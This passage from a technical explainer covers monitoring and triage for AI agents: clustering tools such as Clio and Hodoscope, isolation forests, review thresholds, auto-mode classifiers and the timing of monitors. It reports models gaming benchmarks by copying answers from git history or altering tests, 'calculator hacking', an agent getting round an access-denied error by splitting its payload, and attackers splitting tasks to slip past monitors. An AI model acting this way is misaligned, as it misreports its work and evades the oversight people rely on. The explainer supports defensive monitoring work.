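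The same abstraction would hide Dana's theft, because the summary in the table could describe thousands of legitimate replies. An operator can reduce this problem by keeping a few exact fields beside the summary, such as the recipient's domain and the least trusted source in the context. Summaries also introduce a risk, because agent logs contain text written by strangers, which can mislead the summarising model just as it misled the email agent.

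### Two ways of grouping

The k-means algorithm starts with *k* provisional centres. It assigns each run to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its runs, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance

Σ ‖*xᵢ* − *μ*₍ᵢ₎‖²

where *xᵢ* is a run's list of numbers and *μ*₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of its cluster. The analyst has to choose *k*, and every run has to join a cluster. Suppose seven runs make 3, 4, 5, 38, 40, 42 and 90 tool calls. With *k* = 2, the best division puts the run with 90 calls in the same cluster as the three audits and moves that cluster's centre from 40 to 52.5. The strangest run is now an ordinary member of a group.

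HDBSCAN groups runs by density instead. It links runs that have close neighbours, starting with the closest, and keeps the groups that persist as the distance allowed for a link increases. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size rather than the number of clusters, and the algorithm labels isolated runs as noise. With a minimum size of three, it would find the lookups and the audits and label the run with 90 calls as noise. This is useful for finding odd runs, but real logs rarely have such clear gaps, and a low minimum can produce hundreds of tiny clusters.

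### Clio

Anthropic chose k-means for the best-documented system of this kind. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it finds patterns in conversations with Claude:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Software computes simpler attributes, such as the number of turns.
2. An embedding model converts each answer into 768 numbers, and k-means groups them, often into thousands of clusters.
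3. A larger model reads 50 summaries from a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a title and a description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.
4. The model arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad subjects down to specific tasks.
5. Analysts browse the hierarchy as a map or a tree, and can colour it by language, growth or safety score.

Tamkin and colleagues also tried other clustering algorithms, but found that k-means worked surprisingly well because conversations vary continuously and don't form clearly separate groups. They estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, an operator could afford to examine every conversation, not only those a classifier had flagged.

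#### Accuracy

To test Clio as a whole, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects. Clio formed its own small clusters, and the researchers then had it assign each cluster to a known subject. It put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of conversations, about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute the lower figure partly to Claude's reluctance to write and discuss such material.

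In a separate manual check of real data, 96% of 200 summaries were accurate, and the errors were mostly omissions in summaries of long conversations about several subjects. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

These are good results for measuring what people commonly do with an assistant. They are less informative about how well Clio finds rare uses, because each artificial topic had roughly a thousand conversations and the researchers knew all the topics in advance. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

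Their cost estimate assumes clusters of about 100 conversations, which helps explain this. If five conversations from a new kind of attack joined a cluster of 100, two or three of them would be among the 50 examples given to the naming model. The model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the examples, so the title probably wouldn't mention the attack. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because they could reveal how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

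#### Privacy

Clio's ordinary reports have four layers of privacy protection. The small model leaves private details out of its summaries, the system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, the model that names clusters also omits private details, and another model removes any cluster description that still contains them. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated grader found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

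In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio, not the live system. The copy contained artificial medical conversations, and they recovered the user's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and began a pilot in August 2026 that lets outside researchers use it. External auditors for the pilot could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the auditors did not consider attacks by the outside researchers or people they know. Their objection is reasonable because auditors can only rule out the attackers they consider.

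Unlike ordinary reports, Anthropic's safety investigations don't apply the minimum cluster sizes or remove descriptions containing private details, and authorised staff can link the results to accounts. This is necessary for banning an abuser, but it means the privacy results for ordinary reports don't apply to these investigations.

#### Coordinated misuse

In one safety investigation, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff examined the accounts, concluded that they belonged to an automated spam operation, and removed them. Another cluster contained sexual role-play requests that came from many accounts but shared the same elaborate prompt structure. Another investigation led staff to accounts reselling access to Claude.

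Several of these operations varied their wording enough to evade a search for identical text, but Clio could still group them because their requests had similar meanings. These are real discoveries, although Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many suspicious clusters were harmless or how many operations Clio missed.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and analysts looked for clusters where its ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This method could not reveal errors that Claude and the classifiers shared.

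### Searching agent transcripts

Conversations with an assistant are usually short enough to summarise in two sentences. *Analyzing long agent transcripts* notes that an agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and introduces Docent, a tool that the research organisation Transluce released in 2025. An analyst describes a behaviour, a language model searches every transcript for it, and Docent groups the matches. In one set of hacking exercises, Docent revealed that GPT-4o had responded to repeated failure by writing nonsense about "chestnut facts".

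Transluce's *Search and clustering* no longer recommends Docent's original search page as the main method. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes the newer approach, in which a coding agent writes a plan with one step that reads each transcript separately and a later step that groups the findings. An analyst might first ask which missing files each agent tried to open, then group the answers by cause. Transluce's *Docent Agent* gives an example that keeps dividing groups of failures until each is specific enough for a developer to fix.

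The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used AI tools to find and correct cheating in its own tests of agents, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Hugging Face grouped the actions it recovered after the July intrusion.

Such searches are flexible, but the question still limits what they find. An analyst who asks only about failed runs will miss an agent that passes by cheating. Fixed answer categories can likewise miss new kinds of failure. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for groups of agents, has an option that lets a model describe an anomaly in its own words instead of choosing from a list. These descriptions can be inconsistent, so the paper suggests grouping or standardising them afterwards.

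### Comparing groups of agents

Zhong and colleagues avoid asking a question about misconduct in advance. Their tool, Hodoscope, compares groups of runs, such as those by different models on the same test, and highlights actions that are much more common in one group. It places the embedded summaries on a two-dimensional map and estimates how densely each group fills each part. For group *g* at point *p*, the difference is

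Δ(*p*) = *f*_g(*p*) − average of the other groups' *f*(*p*)

where *f* is a group's density. A reviewer starts with an action where the difference is large, then moves to others that are both distinctive and far from those already examined. This stops the reviewer from reading fifty versions of the same action.

Zhong and colleagues applied Hodoscope to Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, had an unusual cluster of actions that read the project's history. The test's designers had left the original code in that history, and the agent was copying it. The researchers reported the problem and the maintainers fixed it. MiniMax-M2.5's score then fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds.

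Scores also fell for four other models, by about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks and that each of those four models passed two fewer. Ordinary variation between runs might explain some of these drops, but it is much less likely to explain MiniMax-M2.5's larger drop and longer running time.

Hodoscope also rediscovered two known forms of cheating. ImpossibleBench tasks have no honest solution, and GPT-5 had altered the tests or added special cases to pass them. In a faulty version of SWE-bench, the model iQuest-Coder had looked up the official fixes in the project's Git history. Only 79 of its 4,006 actions used `git log`, but they formed a visible cluster.

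The table shows how many actions a reviewer would examine, on average, before reaching one that clearly involved cheating:

| Method of choosing actions | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| HDBSCAN, comparing groups | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

HDBSCAN did worse, even with its minimum cluster size tuned using the correct answers. It learned clusters from the other groups and flagged actions that fitted none of them. This doesn't distinguish a one-off oddity from a habit common in one group, and on SWE-bench it did worse than reading at random.

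The previously unknown flaw was the easiest to find, because MiniMax-M2.5 cheated so often on Commit0 that a person reading its actions in random order would have reached an example after about six actions. The ImpossibleBench result is stronger evidence for the method, because only 1.1% of actions there involved the target behaviour. In all three cases, a reviewer still had to recognise the cheating, and the reviewers were the tool's developers.

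### Calculator hacking

OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information, a behaviour called "calculator hacking". An open-ended search could have found this before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic from the GPT-5 series.

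One method takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. An automated audit then searches the new replies for unfamiliar misconduct. Researchers applied this method to GPT-5.1 retrospectively and concluded that the audit would have found calculator hacking before release. They describe this as limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

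Finding a behaviour also doesn't mean the developer can predict how common it will be. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live product.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, an auditor would need to sample about 8,500 random replies at the actual rate, but about 176,000 at the forecast rate. Clustering would need more replies, since a single example can't form a group. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of containing a case.

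### Tasks split across sessions

Grouping similar conversations works when an abuser repeats the same request, as the spam operation did, but less well when an attacker divides a project into different tasks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an example that began with suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed the campaign, which it calls GTG-1002, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. They divided the work into tasks that each looked innocent and told Claude it was helping with defensive security tests.

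A clustering system that treats each session separately would probably scatter the steps of one attack across different clusters. A request to list the services on a server would join other network administration, and a request to summarise a database would join other data analysis. To connect the steps, the operator first has to group sessions by something they share, such as an account, a target or a credential, and then compare the groups. If one account maps an organisation's network on Monday and sorts passwords stolen from that organisation on Wednesday, the two sessions together are more suspicious than either alone.

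If each of twenty sessions were only 1.5 times as common among attackers as among other users, and the sessions were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. But sessions from one person's project are not independent, and a legitimate security tester would produce much the same sequence. Grouping sessions lets the operator see the whole project, but the operator still needs to know whether the target gave permission. The GTG-1002 case illustrates why grouping across sessions is useful, but it isn't evidence that clustering detected the campaign.

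### Isolation forests

Clustering helps an analyst understand many runs at once. An operator can rank individual runs with an isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in *Isolation Forest* (2008). The method works because a few random cuts are usually enough to separate an unusual point from the rest.

The algorithm draws a random sample, often of 256 runs. It picks a random feature, such as the number of attachments, and splits the sample at a random value between the smallest and the largest. It then splits each part again, which produces a tree. If 255 runs have between 0 and 10 attachments and one has 100, the first split on that feature has a 90% chance of isolating the odd run. The algorithm builds perhaps 100 such trees from different samples and calculates the score

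*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

where *h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate the run and *c* is the expected number for a sample of that size. For *n* runs,

*c* = 2*H*(*n* − 1) − 2(*n* − 1)/*n*

where *H*(*m*) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. When *n* is 256, *c* is about 10.2.

| Average splits to isolate the run | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.58 |
| 10.2 (average depth) | 0.50 |
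| 15 | 0.36 |

A run isolated after four splits therefore scores 0.76. This score is not the probability that the run is an attack, or even that it is abnormal, and the operator still has to choose an alarm level from past harmless runs. To save time, the algorithm usually stops after eight levels and estimates how many more splits the remaining runs would need.

Isolation forests are fast and need no labels, but irrelevant features dilute the important ones. If a run is unusual on only one of 30 features, a tree's first eight splits have about a 24% chance of using that feature, so most trees would treat the run as normal. Adding every available field to the model can therefore make it worse at finding a theft that is visible in only one of them.

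### Sequences and graphs

An isolation forest that receives only totals has no record of whether the email agent read the web page before or after it sent the contracts. Sequence models use the order of events. DeepLog (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) trained a neural network to predict the next type of log message from those just before it, and raised an alarm if the actual message was not among the most likely candidates. LogBERT (Guo, Yuan and Wu, 2021) instead hid some messages and predicted them from the messages on both sides. This gives the model more context, but it has to wait for the later messages, which makes it less useful for stopping an action in progress.

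Both systems were designed for ordinary software, whose log messages come from a fixed set of templates. For an agent, the operator has to reduce each step to a type, such as "fetch public page" or "send attachment". The model can then score each step's surprise as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that step. If sending an attachment straight after reading a web page has a probability of 1 in 4,000, its surprise is 8.3, compared with 0.7 for a step with a probability of 1 in 2.

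The average surprise of Dana's five-step run would be about 2.2 if the other four steps each had a probability of one-half. If the same theft occurred in a 100-step run, the average would be 0.77, barely higher than normal. Scoring each run by its most surprising step avoids this dilution, but longer runs then trigger more false alarms. If harmless steps are this surprising once in 4,000 times, about 2.5% of harmless 100-step runs will contain one. The operator therefore needs separate alarm levels for short and long runs.

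Dubey's telemetry monitor applied the same idea to language-model agents by predicting measurements of the next step. Its uneven results suggest that sequence models can find some agent failures but need retraining when the agent's model changes.

When a system has several agents, the most informative pattern may be which agents communicate with which others. An operator can represent this as a graph, where each agent, tool, file or memory entry is a node, and each message, read or write is an edge between two nodes. Twenty agents have 380 possible one-way links. If they normally use only 25, a message on a new link stands out even when its text and length are ordinary. The operator can also search the graph for a path from an untrusted source to an outside address. This search would find Dana's theft even if the operator knew nothing about the hidden instruction.

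*G-Safeguard* (2025) trains a neural network on graphs of messages between agents to identify those under attack, then cuts their connections to the others. Like other classifiers trained on labelled attacks, it has difficulty detecting new ones. A detector that learns only from normal graphs avoids this problem, but it will also flag a harmless reorganisation of the agents' work. Graphs also depend on complete records. If two agents communicate through an unlogged file store, the graph has no edge between them.

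### Rare is not the same as malicious

Sommer and Paxson explained in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why machine learning had succeeded in many fields but rarely in working intrusion-detection systems. Learning algorithms are good at finding more of what they have already seen, but anomaly detection requires them to recognise what is missing from their training data. Normal network traffic also varies enormously. An analyst still has to work out what a correctly detected anomaly means, and mistakes can have serious consequences. Sommer and Paxson recommended using anomaly detection for a narrow task, with a clear account of the threat.

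Most of this applies to agents, whose work can vary more than network traffic. In the service with a million daily runs, flagging the most unusual 0.1% would produce 1,000 alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless. Many may come from a new customer's first run or the last step of an annual audit.

Clustering reduces the number of flagged runs a reviewer has to read. If 1,000 flagged runs form 40 groups, the reviewer can read three from each group, or 120 in total. Model-written labels also make the results easier to interpret. An analyst learns much more from "Generated search keywords for the same subject from many accounts" than from a score of 0.76. However, the label may be wrong, and a reviewer who reads only a few runs from each group can easily miss one attack in a large group of harmless runs.

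Clustering and anomaly detection are better used to discover problems than to decide what to block. Once people have confirmed a new kind of misconduct, they can write a rule for it or add examples to a judge's instructions. Zhong and colleagues tried adding six examples from ImpossibleBench. The examples raised GPT-4o-mini's area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.68, but lowered that of GPT-5.4-mini, set to high reasoning effort, from 0.97 to 0.93. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the share of cheating runs that GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus too narrowly on those forms of cheating. Adding examples can therefore make a judge worse, so an operator should test the new instructions before using them.

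### Simple methods and easy datasets

A 2024 review by Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger found that most anomalies in the log datasets commonly used to test sequence models had little to do with the order of events. A simple detector could find many of them by counting messages or checking for message types that never occur in normal logs. High scores on those datasets are therefore poor evidence that a neural network has learned anything useful about sequences.

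Dubey's simple checks and Salesforce's counts of calls suggest the same approach for agents. An operator should start with a count, a list of previously unseen events and a table of transitions, and add a neural network only if it finds real cases that these simpler methods miss.

Order can still matter. Reading a web page and then sending a contract is different from sending the contract first, although both runs have the same event counts. A transition table is enough to tell them apart. A longer sequence model becomes useful when the important events are many steps apart. A fair test of such a model needs runs in which only the order of events reveals the problem.

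### Attacks that look like ordinary work

Some attacks look normal in every representation that the operator records. If the email agent regularly sends contracts to new suppliers, a run that steals one contract might have the usual sequence, length and subject. No algorithm can separate two runs whose recorded features are identical, a limit that Helman and Liepins described for misuse detection in general.

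The operator can use measures that work even when the theft isn't statistically unusual. In Dana's case, trust labels would show that the decision to send the contracts drew on an untrusted web page, and a governance rule could hold the message for approval. A baseline for each agent may also reveal behaviour that is ordinary for the company but unusual for that agent.

Other attacks are distinctive but common. A thousand similar thefts will form a dense cluster, so HDBSCAN won't label them as noise. Isolation forests have the same problem. If 1% of runs contain the same attack, a sample of 256 runs includes only two or three of them, and they are still fairly easy to isolate. If 20% do, the sample includes about 51, and they look like a normal type of task.

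Hodoscope handles this case better because it compares groups and does not require an action to be rare. MiniMax-M2.5's copying was common in its own runs but unusual compared with other models. If every model had copied the answers equally often, though, the comparison would have shown almost no difference. In that case, an operator can compare the current runs with those from before an update or with runs on a task where the shortcut doesn't exist.

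When no clean comparison is available, reviewers can only read examples from every large cluster, including those that look normal. This is practical for clusters of thousands of runs because reviewers read only a few from each. Anthropic staff discovered a spam operation only after looking at the accounts behind a large cluster of conversations, none of which broke a rule individually.

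## From alert to decision

Detectors, joined signals and clusters all give the operator runs to check, usually more than reviewers can read. The operator has to decide which runs people will read, how soon, and what the agent may do in the meantime.

### Setting a threshold

Suppose reviewing a harmless run costs *F*, missing a theft costs *M*, and *p* is the probability that a particular run is a theft. Reviewing the run is worthwhile if

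*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a five-minute review costs $10 and a theft costs $100,000, the operator should review every run with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a theft. In a service with 10 attacks among a million daily runs, evidence that multiplies the odds by ten is enough to justify a review. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) also describes triage as cost-sensitive, because missed attacks and needless investigations do unequal damage.

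If a detector catches 90% of attacks when it flags 1% of harmless runs, and its scores for harmful and harmless runs follow normal distributions of equal width, the cost rule would send about 7,300 runs a day to reviewers. A team that can handle only 200 a day has to set a higher threshold.

| Reviews a day | False-positive rate this allows | Attacks among the reviewed runs, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
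| 200 | 0.02% | 5.2 |
| 400 | 0.04% | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7.0 |
| 7,300 | 0.7% | 8.8 |

With 200 reviews, the team can handle about 195 false alarms in a million runs, or roughly one in 5,100. This means reading the 200 highest-scoring runs. If the operator kept the 1% threshold and reviewers picked 200 of the 10,000 alerts at random, they would reach an attack only once every five or six days.

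An operator who stops at 200 reviews is acting as if a missed theft cost about $1,900. If the true cost is $100,000, adding reviewers would save far more than it cost, since another 200 reviews would cost $2,000 a day and find three more thefts every four days. This assumes that reviewers recognise a theft and can still stop it. If the contracts have already been stolen, *M* should include only the harm that a review can still prevent.

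Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also treat review capacity as fixed and look for the monitor that detects the most misuse within it. They allow false positives on up to 10% of harmless runs. That limit is reasonable for comparing monitors, but in the million-run service a 10% rate would produce 100,000 false alerts a day, about 500 times what the team can read.

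### Triage in stages

Operators can get more from the same 200 reviews by running automated checks first. In this example, which uses invented rates, a simple filter screens all million runs, a language model checks the runs the filter flags, and people review those that remain.

| Stage | Harmless runs still flagged | Attacks still flagged, of 10 | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter | 10,000 | 9.0 | Attacks unlike those it was built to find |
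| Model-based review | 190 | 8.0 | Attacks with a plausible excuse in the transcript |
| Human review | 2 | 7.2 | Attacks that reviewers lack the time or context to recognise |

Eight attacks reach the reviewers instead of five, and the expensive model reads only 1% of runs. But later stages cannot recover a run that an earlier stage discarded, so the first filter should flag generously. A false alarm there adds only a model call.

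Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives real figures for two automated stages. In auto mode, a classifier replaces the user's approval of risky actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The first stage is a fast yes-or-no filter instructed to lean towards blocking. If the filter would block an action, the classifier checks the action again, this time reasoning at length.

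On 10,000 real actions, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. Those cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

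In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a harsher test of this weakness, in which researchers gave the agent deliberately ambiguous tasks and auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the user's permission. Neither this figure nor Anthropic's estimates the miss rate in ordinary use, but the gap between them shows how much a measured miss rate depends on the choice of cases.

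The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, which could bias the classifier toward approval, and the tool results, which could contain hidden instructions. In Dana's run, the classifier would receive her request for delivery terms and the tool calls sending three contracts to an address she had never mentioned, and it could flag the mismatch without the web page.

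Pramod and colleagues found support for judging actions in this way. On their benchmark of about 6,200 mostly simulated transcripts, monitors that judged the agent's actions detected instructions hidden in tool results with an area under the curve of 0.99. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, about the same as guessing.

### Estimating what was missed

Operators can estimate how many harmful runs each stage misses by having people read a random sample of the runs it discarded. If reviewers read a fraction *s* of the discarded runs and find *k* harmful ones, the estimated number missed is *k*/*s*.

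Suppose an operator wants to know how often agents exceed their permissions. In a month, the model clears 300,000 runs that the filter flagged. Reviewers read 1,500 of these and find six violations, which suggests that the model missed about 1,200 across all 300,000 (95% confidence interval 440 to 2,600). They also read 1,500 of the 29.7 million runs that the filter did not flag and find no violations. The true rate in that group could still be 0.2%, or about 59,000 violations.

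If the system correctly caught 800 violations that month, its recall would be about 40% if the filter missed none, but just over 1% if the filter missed 59,000. The sample provides useful information about the model-based review but very little about the filter. A language model could read a much larger sample of unflagged runs, but it would still miss the kinds of violations it normally misses.

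Random sampling almost never finds rare attacks. If two of the nearly one million runs discarded each day are attacks, a team that read 50 random discarded runs a day would find an attack about once every 27 years.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It then assigns a category and severity, and sends suspicious cases to people.

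Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day, and many of these came from deliberate testing by staff. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity. Like Salesforce's 30 alerts a day, this rate is evidence only that people can handle the workload.

OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as some they had not. This is weak evidence of high recall, because employees mostly report behaviour that is easy to notice, which a monitor is also likely to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 incidents are obvious and 900 are subtle. Employees report 40 incidents, all obvious, while the monitor catches all the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The monitor would then catch every reported incident but only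 19% of all incidents.

The evidence would be weaker still if there were only a few reports. Even if the reported cases were typical, catching ten out of ten would be compatible with recall as low as 69%. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

One of the monitor's developers has said that several monitors, including some older models, review each run. This partly addresses the concern that a model might overlook or conceal misconduct by a copy of itself. However, models from the same company tend to share errors.

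The monitor covered all but 0.1% of internal coding traffic, but OpenAI later said that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on this coding work rather than on research workloads. The absence of alerts at the highest level is therefore not evidence about the research environment where the July incident began.

### Review after a session or before an action

Dana's run took 51 seconds. A monitor that reads the session half an hour later could help the company warn the supplier, block the address and protect other users, but the contracts would already be gone. When an agent works for eight hours, a review after the session ends could come more than eight hours after the harm.

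Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. In one of their transcripts, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data at message 68. The usual metrics would count a flag at message 71 as a detection, but it would come too late to prevent the theft.

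The median interval was ten messages when a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and two when the instructions came from a tool result. A monitor that checked every ten messages would usually miss the shorter interval. All 17 monitor configurations timed their flags poorly on the split requests, including those with high conventional scores.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may work freely inside a restricted area called the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent reviews any action that would leave the sandbox before Codex takes it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas without the reviewer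 it would have asked 720 times.

In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of those caused by hidden instructions. It does not review actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

| Timing | Delay | Cost | Harm it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
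| After the session | Until the session ends, plus up to 30 minutes at OpenAI | A model reads the whole run; the agent never waits | Later consequences and repetition |
| During the session | Depends on how often the monitor checks | More computing; people must be on call | The rest of a long run |
| Before an action | The action waits for a verdict | A model call for each checked action; some wrong denials | The action itself |

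A wrong denial often does little harm, because the agent can try another route. Under the cost formula, a check before an action can therefore use a much lower threshold than an alert that wakes somebody at night. Anthropic's auto mode has a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action. If errors were independent, it would block at least one harmless action in about 8% of runs with 20 checked actions. That would overwhelm human reviewers, but it is tolerable when each error leads to only one retry. Auto mode stops and asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

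An operator can check single actions to stop obvious harm and review complete sessions to find attacks split into innocent-looking steps.

### The 30-minute targets

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes another staged system. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing. Since the July incident, OpenAI has been extending its monitoring to all work in which a model can use tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required for the activity it covers.

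OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

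Under the second target, the agent stops while responders investigate an alert they are unsure about. They often need hours to understand the agent's transcript. The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive, because any alert that responders cannot quickly explain will interrupt research.

These are goals, and OpenAI has not published how often it meets them. The one-hour target starts when the monitor surfaces a problem, not when the agent first misbehaves. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement after studying the incident, so it doesn't show how the monitor would perform on an unfamiliar one.

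### Alert fatigue and feedback

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, suggests measuring fatigue by the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody decides on, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. In the cost example, a team that could review only 200 of the 7,300 daily alerts would leave 97% of them without a decision. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which security teams ignored 62% of all alerts.

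Experimental evidence suggests that people who supervise agents become fatigued. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

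Anthropic was promoting auto mode, and the testers had no real project to protect. Some of the fall may also reflect which testers got that far, since people who approve everything quickly see more requests. Security analysts investigating a short queue would presumably do better. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat routine human approval as a reliable safety layer. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943.

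People also avoid checks that interrupt them too often. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall in its automated code reviewer to make it more precise, because it expected people to bypass one that raised too many false alarms.

Operators can reduce future alerts by adding harmless runs to the baseline after review and changing the agent when reviewers confirm misconduct. IT Brief UK describes a coding agent that met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting a payload into innocent-looking steps. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour. Rewriting them made similar incidents less common but did not eliminate them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal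 access to another model after seeing new kinds of failure, then built evaluations from those failures.

Feedback can also preserve mistakes. *CORTEX* (2025) mentions a system that learns from analysts' past decisions and automatically closes alerts that look benign. If tired analysts dismissed a certain kind of attack, such a system would learn to dismiss it too, and nobody would see the next example. Having people review a random 1% of automatically closed alerts would give the operator a chance to notice such mistakes. Recording "harmless" and "cause known" as separate verdicts also helps, because an alert can have a familiar cause and still be dangerous.

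### Testing with known bad runs

A day without alerts may mean that nothing happened or that a log feed has failed. An operator can tell which by regularly injecting known bad runs. If the system normally catches 90% of them, the chance of it missing five in a row is 1 in 100,000, so five tests a day would expose a complete failure within a day. A fall from 90% to 80% is much harder to detect. Comparing the catch rate across two periods would take about 200 tests in each, or 40 days per period.

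Anthropic had the AI safety company Apollo Research inject synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions for two weeks. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened auto mode, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Keeping some attacks secret matters because the developer might otherwise fix only the examples it was shown.

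OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test its controls. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys such as a password that no legitimate task requires. Almost any use of a decoy deserves a review, so tripwires can have very few false positives, but they don't detect an agent that never uses one.

Injected runs can test the reviewers as well. Hiding five among 200 daily cases would take up 2.5% of the team's time and show how often reviewers recognise an attack. The operator has to label the injected runs in a separate record so that they don't enter the baseline or lead someone to shut down a live service.

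A test of a monitoring system should cover every step from the alert to somebody stopping the run. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents scanning the company's research network. The on-call staff investigated but advised that the evaluation could continue.

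## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

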